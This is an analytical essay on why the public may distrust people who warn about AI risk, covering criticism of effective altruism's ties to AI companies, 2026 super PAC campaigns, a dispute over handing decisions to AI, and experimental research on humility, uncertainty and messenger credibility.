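Most people who make the third accusation also fear AI, and they complain that the movement is too gentle with AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to these companies and that other people should take the lead. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping the companies is not why safety advocates raise the alarm, but that many advocates risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

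Daniel Filan, one of the experts McLean interviewed, compared the AI companies with oil companies. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He asked readers to imagine that Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and that Greta Thunberg might one day tire of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety works like this in 2022, when two of the largest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

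The ties are well documented. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on effective altruism's main forum, points out that three of the movement's largest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, were early investors in Anthropic. It adds that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over the company. Safety researchers at AI companies are also tied to their employers by contracts that limit what they may say about them, in some cases for life, according to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*. One reader recalled an international meeting on AI safety where every academic signed the joint statement and nobody with a purely corporate affiliation did.

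Owning shares in AI companies may be the most serious problem. When an employee of Open Philanthropy announced a move to Anthropic, a commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* asked why someone who would help to judge the character of Anthropic's models should accept shares in the company. If the judgement were unfavourable and Anthropic stopped training or releasing a model, that person might lose a fortune. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes how the money also reaches outside evaluators. Effective altruism ranked AI safety as a top cause, and its members took jobs at AI companies. Some of those companies became enormously valuable and made their employees rich, and those employees now donate to effective altruist organisations, including ones that evaluate the companies. The evaluators can end up depending on the people they evaluate even if everyone involved is honest.

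Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made the issue more pressing. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, had predicted that the offering would send billions of dollars to the effective altruism movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) attacked the result from the left, arguing that a movement that promised to help distant strangers increasingly gives its money to its own members.

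Defenders reply that the oil comparison misdescribes what safety researchers believe. Most environmentalists want a future without fossil fuels. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* likens safety researchers to the minority who want to make fossil fuels clean. The researchers expect AI to dominate the future and hope to make it go well. People with that belief would naturally work beside AI developers, so their closeness isn't evidence of corruption. But this leaves open who will argue against building AI at all.

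Others object that critics lump everybody together. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell post, accuses forum members of being on the industry's "money and glory payroll". One member replied that they had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of the author's earlier posts, and another cited a survey in which only 5% of forum users wanted to speed AI up. Employment doesn't always silence people either, since Hubinger was working for Anthropic when he published his estimate. But Kokotajlo's complaint was about remedies, and an employee can announce an alarming probability without proposing anything that would cost the employer money.

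### How "doomer" and "elite" became campaign language

Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped start, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Public First, a rival network that wants tighter regulation, followed months later. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission filings, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, in which Bores was a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises later figures from the same analysis.

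| What the money went on | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All 2026 primaries, both networks | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| For or against Bores, both networks | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| For Bores, all pro-safety super PACs | $19 million | Rogelberg |
| Against Bores, Leading the Future | $8 million | Rogelberg |
| General election races to 26 October, Leading the Future | $7.4 million | Bot Mutiny |

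The two totals for Bores differ, probably because Rogelberg counted every pro-safety group and Sledge counted only the two main networks. On either count, the side that favours regulation was not at a financial disadvantage, and by Rogelberg's figures it spent more than twice as much as its opponents.

Leading the Future mostly attacked Bores over money. *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, called him "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors and "the Effective Altruist community". An affiliate, Think Big PAC, used the same phrase, "bought and sold", in a television advertisement during a candidates' debate, according to Fortune. Bores's allies also attacked their opponents over money, using a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors. The label "doomer" may have meant little to voters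 in the race. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal by a supporter, mocks the super PAC for putting grievances from technology Twitter into glossy mailers and sending them to people who had never heard the word.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, but the result is poor evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher also promised to pursue much the same regulation of AI, and in his victory speech he told both companies that he would not take his cues from them. Before the vote, Bores's campaign said its own polling found that people who had heard negative information about him were more inclined to support him. The campaign had an interest in publishing that finding, but the attacks had at least made him better known.

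Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. The group had accused Bores of serving hidden interests, but it had itself moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

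Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, wrote in September 2026 that effective altruists were trying to restrict Americans' access to the century's most important technology. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), he compared them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. That accusation combines charges of insularity and moral superiority with a motive, the wish for control.

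The US government used similar language that month. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects further attacks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In a 2024 survey, the movement's members were about 70% left-leaning, 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32, which made them easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite.

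According to Forlini, the administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market, so it attacked effective altruism to discredit wider worry about AI before that worry led to legislation. Other critics alleged that the worry itself was the product of a plot. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, described a premeditated campaign by a network of donors, researchers and political groups. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, claimed in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the movement had orchestrated the publicity for Coxon's resignation, but he thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt. Planning an announcement with friends is ordinary politics and does not make the announcement false.

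Little evidence suggests that these attacks weakened belief in the danger. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the attacks began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Many other things happened in the same weeks, so the attacks may still have done some damage that rising alarm concealed.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

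In November 2026 some people who warn about AI risk were accused of wanting to surrender human agency, a charge that had little to do with money or manner. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping humans in charge would lead to avoidable deaths. They compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer.

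The evidence came partly from unnamed sources and partly from Amodei's own words. Speaking of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in February, he had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Mills quoted rivals who rejected any handover, including Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called the expectation of a handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and added that not everyone who expects it thinks it would be good.

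Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency, any more than it should accept a dictator who decides faster. He pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he did not address the remarks Axios had quoted, and Axios stood by its report.

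He then accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. All of them had commercial reasons to care how the argument looked. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and that Wednesday its shares dipped below their price on the day of the offering, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

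Amodei could not answer the accusation about values by speaking humbly or selling all his shares. A listener could believe that he is honest, modest and indifferent to money, and still distrust him because he might want a future that the listener does not. On the usual trust scales, this is a doubt about benevolence, and people who fear AI as much as he does can share it. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) warned that some utilitarians at AI companies dream of a universe full of blissful machines and might risk human extinction to get it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so he can't be dismissed as an opponent of warnings about AI risk.

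### How to separate motive from manner

A fairly simple experiment could test these explanations against each other. Researchers would show everyone the same warning, but tell some people that the speaker owns shares in an AI company and others that the speaker gave up such shares in order to talk. Half of each group would read a version that admits uncertainty, and the other half one that sounds superior. If motive matters more, the shares should change trust a great deal and the tone only slightly, with the opposite result if manner matters more. Tone might also matter only for speakers with nothing to gain, because people may read an executive's modesty as public relations. An extra version, in which the speaker hopes that AI will one day make most important decisions, would measure distrust of the speaker's values.

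The experiment would have to account for listeners who infer motives from manner. Someone who sounds superior may seem to want status or control, as Ball and Sankar suspect, even if the text mentions no such wish. Researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards what they think the speaker wants. If a haughty tone alone makes them suspect greed, humility would help after all, by making the speaker's motives look better.

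Researchers could also survey public trust in the same person before and after a real resignation, because leaving a company changes a person's financial interest but probably not their way of talking. Comparing professors with chief executives is less useful, because the two groups differ in wealth, manner and much else.

Any such study should also measure whether people believe the warning, since distrust of motives can make them believe it more or less. People who think executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors will discount it, while those who think the same executives are greedy enough to risk other people's lives may take it more seriously, as Williams and Kokotajlo do.

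## Whether arrogance lowers trust and humility restores it

Psychologists have tested how much a speaker's manner affects trust, though with scientists in other fields and not with people who warn about AI. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, from five studies with 2,034 people in the US. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

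Their measure of intellectual humility has four parts: openness to changing one's views, respect for other people's views, a lack of overconfidence, and an ego that does not depend on being right. A low score is close to a rating of arrogance. In one item, respondents judge whether scientists "believe that their ideas are usually better than other people's ideas", and saying that they do is nearly the same as calling them elitist.

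### How the experiments made a scientist seem arrogant

In study 1, 298 people, half of them liberal and half conservative, rated scientists in general. Those who thought scientists were humbler also trusted them more, with a correlation of 0.62 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Trust was most strongly linked to scientists' perceived respect for other people's views (also 0.62) and less strongly to their perceived lack of overconfidence (0.46). Liberals saw more humility in scientists than conservatives did, but the link between humility and trust remained after the researchers controlled for politics.

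People who already trust scientists may assume they have other good qualities, including humility, so study 1 cannot show that humility causes trust. *Intellectual humility predicts trust in science and scientists and climate change skepticism* (2025) found that people who are humble about their own views tend to trust scientists more. Koetke and colleagues also controlled for people's own humility, and the link between scientists' perceived humility and trust remained.

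The next three studies were experiments. In study 2, 317 people read an article about Susan Moore, an invented scientist working on a treatment for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague said that Moore "is not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague said that she "is not afraid to assert what she knows". The article included other cues to arrogance as well, since that quotation alone could almost pass for praise. A neutral version did not describe her character. On a five-point scale of humility, readers gave Moore 4.19 in the humble version, 3.61 in the neutral one and 2.70 in the arrogant one.

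Study 3 used the same method with 369 people and featured a male or female psychologist who studied conversations between political opponents. In Study 4, 371 people saw a climate scientist who recommended eating more plants and whose name suggested she was white, Black or Latina. This study omitted the neutral version. The researchers detected no effect of gender or ethnicity.

### What arrogance cost and what humility gained

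Readers used the Muenster inventory to rate the scientist's expertise, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 7. The last two columns show the differences between the average ratings.

| Study | Humble | Neutral | Arrogant | Cost of arrogance | Gain from humility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.43 | 6.17 | 5.62 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 6.46 | 5.98 | 5.33 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 6.28 | not tested | 5.30 | unknown | unknown |

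In study 2, arrogance lowered trust in the scientist about twice as much as humility raised it. The increase from humility was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it, although in a further analysis the data were almost four times as likely if humility had an effect as if it had none. In study 3, arrogance again had the larger effect, but the increase from humility was significant too. In study 4, trust differed by 0.98 between the humble and arrogant versions, but without a neutral version, we can't tell how much of that difference came from each.

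Koetke and colleagues suggest that people expect scientists to be fairly humble and react badly when one isn't. The limits of the rating scale could also explain the result, because a scientist who starts at 6.17 out of 7 can gain at most 0.83 points but can lose more than five. Arrogance also made readers' ratings vary more, and relative to the spread of the ratings, the loss from arrogance and the gain from humility in study 3 are almost equal. The experiments are therefore better evidence that arrogance does harm than that humility doesn't help.

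A real speaker may have more room to gain trust than Susan Moore did. Average trust in scientists in the 68-country survey was about two-thirds of the way up the scale, while trust in Moore started about 86% of the way up a different scale. The comparison is rough because different people answered different questions. The head of an AI company would probably start lower than either, but the experiments don't show that a humble sentence or two can win back someone who already distrusts the speaker.

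Even the arrogant scientists received average trust ratings between 5.3 and 5.6, well above the midpoint of 4, so arrogance weakened trust without turning it into distrust. Readers mainly thought an arrogant scientist cared less about other people, though they also thought her slightly less expert. The description of the scientist explained between 19% and 26% of the variation in benevolence ratings, compared with 6% to 14% for expertise ratings.

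The researchers excluded many participants who failed attention checks or other tests, and in study 2 the sample fell from 517 to 317. In study 3 the final groups were uneven, with 146 people in the humble version, 110 in the neutral one and 113 in the arrogant one. If more people were excluded from some versions than from others, the groups may have differed in more than what they read. The gap between humble and arrogant scientists was large in all three experiments, so uneven exclusions probably would not fully explain it, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on the exact ratio of trust lost through arrogance to trust gained through humility.

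### Arrogance affected belief less than trust

Readers also rated how much they believed the research, again out of 7. In study 2, belief averaged 5.00 for the neutral scientist, 4.85 for the humble one and 4.45 for the arrogant one, so arrogance lowered belief but humility did not raise it. In study 3, the averages were 4.54 for the humble scientist, 4.36 for the neutral one and 4.17 for the arrogant one, and only the difference between humble and arrogant was significant. Across the three experiments, the gap in belief was between a third and a half of the gap in trust.

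Many readers apparently thought worse of the scientist but still accepted most of her findings. This suggests that an arrogant manner would lower people's opinion of someone warning about AI more than it would lower their belief in the warning.

Participants in Study 4 could also ask for tips on switching to a plant-rich diet. Of those who had read about the humble scientist, 36% did, compared with 21% of those who had read about the arrogant one. The difference is substantial, but asking for tips is easier than changing one's diet. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes experiments designed to raise trust in scientists, which found no sign that doing so changed people's health intentions. Perhaps people asked for tips because they liked the humble scientist, and would have ignored the tips later.

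### What happened when scientists spoke for themselves

In the first three experiments, a journalist and a colleague told readers what the scientist was like. People who warn about AI can't count on others to describe them as humble, and their critics may describe them as arrogant. Study 5 tested ways scientists could convey humility themselves. The researchers collected 34 suggestions from 11 specialists in intellectual humility and sorted them into three approaches. They then showed 679 people, chosen to match the US census, an interview with a psychologist about the benefits of taking a break from social media.

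In the personal version, the psychologist admitted that her first predictions had been wrong and credited her graduate students. In the second, she described the limits of her methods and said that one study can't prove something universally true. In the third, she described the limits of her results, acknowledging inconsistent findings and avoiding broad generalisations. A neutral interview left out all of these statements.

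| Interview | Humility (out of 5) | Trustworthiness (out of 7) | Belief in the research (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.70 | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal limits | 3.97 | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of methods | 3.82 | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of results | 3.93 | 6.28 | 4.89 |

Admitting personal limits made the psychologist seem humbler and did not reduce belief in her research. But neither this nor the other two approaches significantly raised her trustworthiness. Koetke and colleagues did find an indirect benefit from admitting personal limits, because readers who thought her humbler trusted her more. That link between humility and trust is a correlation, so it has the same weakness as study 1. All the interviews scored above 6 for trustworthiness, which left little room for improvement.

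Both interviews about the limits of the research lowered belief in it. The psychologist who discussed the limits of her results had the highest average rating for trustworthiness and the lowest for belief in the research. Readers seem to have considered her honest and her findings shakier than they would otherwise have thought.

It was sensible for readers to believe the findings less after learning that they were inconsistent, although Koetke and colleagues call this a backfire. People who warn about AI risk shouldn't count it as a failure unless they want their audience to be as worried as possible, rather than to have an accurate idea of the risk.

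The result is awkward for people who warn about AI, because the biggest uncertainties are about the evidence, not the speaker's character. They can safely say that they used to think differently or that a colleague corrected them. But if they say that the arguments depend on machines nobody has built, some listeners will probably discount the danger. Still, people can doubt the danger and have reason to act on it. Hubinger puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. This implies that it probably won't happen, but many people would still find a 10% risk intolerable. Someone warning about a chance of disaster can therefore admit much more doubt than someone making a claim about what social media does to people.

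### Stating uncertainty in numbers or in words

How a speaker expresses uncertainty can matter more than whether they mention it. The first online experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) gave 1,122 people a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, and some read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the people who produced the figure averaged 4.55 with no uncertainty, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the vague sentence. Trust in the figure fell by a full point with the vague sentence and hardly at all with the range. When the researchers repeated the test, the vague sentence again lowered trust in the figure, but not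 in the people who produced it.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies with COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some were also given a range of 10% to 34%. Even a range that wide did not affect trust in the source. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found the same for projections of future deaths, which are closer to a warning about AI. But vague statements of uncertainty could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

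A LessWrong post, *Paper summary the effects of communicating uncertainty*, took the earlier results as a reason to be candid with the public. That seems right within limits. Statisticians calculate the range around an unemployment figure from a survey, but nobody can calculate the chance of extinction that way, so experts rely on personal judgement, and their estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that people trusted and used information less when a label described the evidence behind it as low or uncertain in quality. Explaining the reason for the label did not help. Giving a range for the chance of extinction may therefore help a warner less than giving a range for unemployment helps a statistician, at least among listeners who, like Philip Ball, ask where the numbers came from.

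Experts can lose credibility by disagreeing in public, as Hinton and LeCun do about AI risk, and neither can fix that by speaking modestly. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while disagreement among experts slightly lowered it. Both effects were only about a tenth of the usual spread in people's ratings. An experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty* found a larger effect. Doctors who contradicted each other about a medicine got a credibility score of 51, compared with 62 for doctors who gave ambiguous information.

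*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) cites research in which expert agreement increased support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion. A community with a reputation for insularity is especially likely to face that suspicion.

Stating uncertainty seems to have little overall effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experimental studies and found no overall effect on trust in the speaker, with 23 of the 28 showing none individually. This average could hide opposite reactions in different people. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reported two earlier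 experiments, on COVID-19 vaccines and extreme weather. People who doubted a claim trusted its source more if the source admitted uncertainty, while people who already agreed trusted the source less. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern, perhaps because their messages were less controversial.

If warnings about AI follow the pattern that Dries and colleagues found, admitting doubt will help most with sceptics and may disappoint people who are already frightened. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) supports the point about sceptics. In that study, sceptical and neutral readers trusted balanced messages more than persuasive ones, and readers who already agreed trusted both equally.

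### Admitting mistakes

Experiments mostly suggest that admitting a mistake does not make scientists look incompetent, although scientists often fear it will. When American adults read about a scientist whose finding another team had failed to reproduce, they trusted a scientist who admitted being wrong more than one who refused to. The admission improved the scientist's standing but did not directly raise trust in science as a whole.

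Describing failures can also make a scientist seem warmer. RealKM (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 US adults saw invented social media posts by a scientist about research that had either succeeded or failed. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned sharing failures boosts perceptions of scientists*, people identified more with a scientist who shared failures and thought that scientist warmer and more open. They also became more willing to support science and look for information about it. Stories about the ordinary process of research had no such benefit, so people apparently responded to the failure itself rather than to seeing how research is done.

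These results fit the personal version in Koetke and colleagues' study 5, in which the psychologist admitted a wrong prediction. But a failed experiment does no harm beyond embarrassing the scientist. A person who regrets helping to build a dangerous technology is admitting something more serious, and listeners may ask why the admission took so long.

### The case for sounding certain

Confidence can still be the better way to get attention and prompt action. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that uncertain wording made messages about science spread less online. A cautious post may therefore reach fewer readers, even if each of them respects its author more. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the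 US in which people who learned how uncertain the evidence was became less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect against COVID-19.

The British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons is one of the best-known confident warnings. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the intelligence assessments included warnings about their limits, which the public version removed or failed to make clear. The public version had a dramatic effect on opinion and helped prepare the way for war. Inspectors then found no active weapons of mass destruction, and an official inquiry called the missing caveats a serious weakness.

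Experiments show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In an online trial about COVID-19 vaccines, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* found that a confident announcement could have some benefits at first, but lost the speaker more trust than an uncertain one when the evidence turned out worse than promised. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a statement from an invented health authority that a vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. When the finding later changed, the authority kept more trust if it had mentioned uncertainty from the start.

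Someone who predicts human extinction won't face that test, because nobody would be alive to judge the prediction. But many people who warn about AI also predict when particular systems will arrive or what they will do, and the public can check those claims. If they confidently give a date and it passes without the predicted event, they may lose the trust their confidence earned.

Research on humility outside science is similarly mixed. *The relationship between trust and humility* (Swain, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 56 works, mostly about workplace leaders. Humble people usually earned more trust, but some studies found no link. The review cites research suggesting that employees may see humble leaders as indecisive, especially when time is short, and may call them hypocrites if the humility looks like a tactic. Both risks apply to people who warn about AI risk, since they say that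 time is short and their critics already suspect them of managing their image.

A speaker can sound certain without being arrogant, for example by stating a frightening conclusion firmly, giving reasons, and answering objections without contempt. In Koetke and colleagues' study 1, respect for other people's views was more closely tied to trust than a lack of overconfidence was. Their experiments can't show how well this approach would build trust, because the arrogant scientists in them were both overconfident and disrespectful.

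The right amount of certainty probably also depends on the audience. Strydhorst and Landrum's *Too sure or not sure enough?* (2026) suggests that people who know a subject trust scientists whose uncertainty matches their own tolerance for it. Charlotte Dries, who led several of the experiments on uncertainty, told Undark in *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that scientists should disclose uncertainty, partly for ethical reasons, but in a form that people can understand and use. Telling parents that superintelligence "may or may not" arrive soon would disclose the uncertainty, but not in a form they could use.

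### How far the results apply to warnings about AI

Participants in these experiments mostly judged invented people from a few paragraphs. They knew nothing else about Susan Moore, so one colleague's remark could shape their whole opinion of her. Someone who has followed Sam Altman for years will not change their mind so easily, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much a change of manner can help a famous speaker. They are a better guide to how people respond to an unfamiliar researcher on the news.

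Participants also gave their ratings immediately after reading. Outside the laboratory, people encounter the same speakers repeatedly, and a slight dislike may fade or harden. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on how repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust over time, although people who warn about AI make such statements for years.

The experiments also left out opponents, who might have told readers that Moore's humility was false or that her caveats proved there was nothing to worry about. Dries and colleagues point out that opponents of regulation exploited scientists' admissions of uncertainty in disputes over tobacco and climate change. AI companies or their political allies could do the same with a warner's doubts. They could also describe the warner in hostile terms, as Hegseth did with "sanctimonious", and the experiments suggest that an unflattering description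 from somebody else can seriously damage trust.

The most serious difference is in what the speakers asked people to accept. The scientists in Koetke and colleagues' research recommended vegetables, conversation and less time on social media, and a person can recommend those modestly without weakening the message. Someone who says that AI companies are endangering everyone is also saying that thousands of other experts are dangerously wrong, and some listeners will find that arrogant however politely the speaker says it.

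## Climate: whether moral superiority and advocacy repel audiences

A warning can also imply that its listeners are behaving badly. Climate scientists have long faced this problem, because their listeners burn fossil fuels and some scientists ask them to fly less or eat less meat. Most people like to think of themselves as good, and when they feel morally judged, they may protect that self-image by criticizing the person they think is judging them.

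### What meat-eaters think of vegetarians

In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) named this reaction and tested it by asking 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Of these students, 47% gave at least one negative word, usually about character, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The students also rated the morality of vegetarians and meat-eaters from -3 to 3, and guessed how vegetarians would rate both groups. On average, they rated vegetarians 0.32 points more moral than meat-eaters, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.89 points. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of -0.52).

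Students who already disliked vegetarians might simply have assumed vegetarians were smug. In a second study, 255 meat-eating students therefore answered the same questions in one of two orders. Half thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, and half did so afterwards. Those who thought about it first rated vegetarians worse, at 3.79 compared with 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher is worse. The difference is modest, about a third of the usual spread in ratings, but the students had learned nothing new about vegetarians from the questions. Two of the nine traits were "judgmental" and "conceited", so some students may only have repeated what they had just been thinking.

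Students who could criticise vegetarians after feeling judged defended meat-eating slightly less strongly than students who had no such chance. Minson and Monin suggested that people who had already attacked the messenger felt "less urge to also burn the message". They had not predicted this result, and it was statistically weak until they adjusted for how harshly each student had rated vegetarians.

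The students also overestimated how harshly vegetarians judged them. In a follow-up survey, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat-eaters' morality at -1.14, but the vegetarians' actual average was -0.33. A speaker can therefore seem to look down on an audience without saying anything contemptuous.

People who have no reason to feel judged may admire the same behaviour. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to pick a burglary suspect from a line-up where the obvious culprit was the only Black man. When someone refused the task and called it offensive, observers preferred that person to one who accused the Black suspect. But observers who had themselves just accused him disliked the person who refused.

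### Stereotypes of activists

Dislike of activists can make their advice less appealing. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues, 2013) describes five studies of how people see environmentalists and feminists. According to Sightline Institute's *Who Me an Environmentalist* (2013), the traits Americans most often gave for a typical environmentalist included "tree-hugger" and "hippie". Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* reports that people felt less motivated to adopt environmentally friendly behaviour when a typical environmentalist recommended it than when the advocate was atypical or had no such description. They were also less willing to associate with typical activists.

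Bashir and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence about the message than Minson and Monin's unexpected result, and they point the other way. But they may have little to do with moral superiority. A "hippie" is unconventional but not necessarily self-righteous, and the judges who scored the words in Minson and Monin's study counted "hippie" as positive. Bashir and colleagues did conclude, in a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society, that "seemingly zealous dedication" could put people off. Their experiments fit the charge of elitism no better than they fit the complaint by some of McLean's interviewees that AI safety's public voices seem extreme or weird.

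Some stereotypes of activists are positive, and movements can benefit from them, according to an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Audiences respond better to atypical environmentalists, which gives some support to Sherman's plan to recruit ordinary people to talk about AI, provided that audiences don't come to see these recruits as typical activists too.

### Climate researchers with large carbon footprints

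In *No One's Perfect*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Shahzeen Attari describes giving a seminar on how people perceive energy use, after which an audience member asked why anyone should listen to a speaker who had flown there. Attari thought the question was irrelevant to the research, but later tested whether such attacks work.

In the first experiments, published in 2016, participants imagined hearing a leading climate researcher advise people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. They then read one of 18 descriptions of how the researcher lived. In one, the researcher had a large home with high energy bills and had not bought efficient appliances. In another, the researcher had a modest home, low bills and a green energy supplier. Participants found the second researcher much more credible and were more inclined to save energy themselves. Energy use at home mattered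 more than flying, perhaps because people see flying as part of the job, although it adds more to a typical researcher's footprint. Inverse's *There Are Two Kinds of Climate Change Hypocrisy That Need to Stop* reports that buying carbon offsets reduced the loss of trust but did not remove it.

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, tested whether a researcher's high energy use at home also reduces support for the policies they recommend. They recruited 3,646 Americans online, and the researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. On a scale from -1 to 1, the researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 when their home energy use was low and 0.07 when it was high. Support for five of the six policies fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Support for renewable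 energy, the most popular policy, fell by 0.07 points, which could be due to chance. Relative to the length of each scale, support for most of the policies fell about a quarter as much as credibility did.

The fall in credibility is partly a result of how credibility was measured. One of the six statements on the scale was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with their advice, and participants who had just read about the researcher's wasteful home could hardly agree. If answers to that statement alone had moved from full agreement to full disagreement, they would have produced about three-quarters of the drop. The fall in policy support doesn't have this problem, so it is more convincing.

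Attari and colleagues also found a much stronger link between credibility and policy support. Of the 34 people who thought the researcher least credible, 26 opposed the carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who thought him most credible supported it. But people who already disliked a carbon tax may have doubted the researcher because he recommended one. The 0.2-point difference is better evidence of the effect of a messenger's behaviour, because the researchers randomly assigned which home each person read about.

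A second study, with 1,772 people, described a researcher who had reduced his carbon footprint. In some versions he had cut his flights to two a year or given up flying. In others he had fitted efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat, or had moved to a smaller house and installed solar panels. Both partial and complete reform restored his credibility to about that of a researcher whose footprint had always been small. Participants apparently judged him by his current behavior and forgave his past behavior.

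### Living by the message without seeming superior

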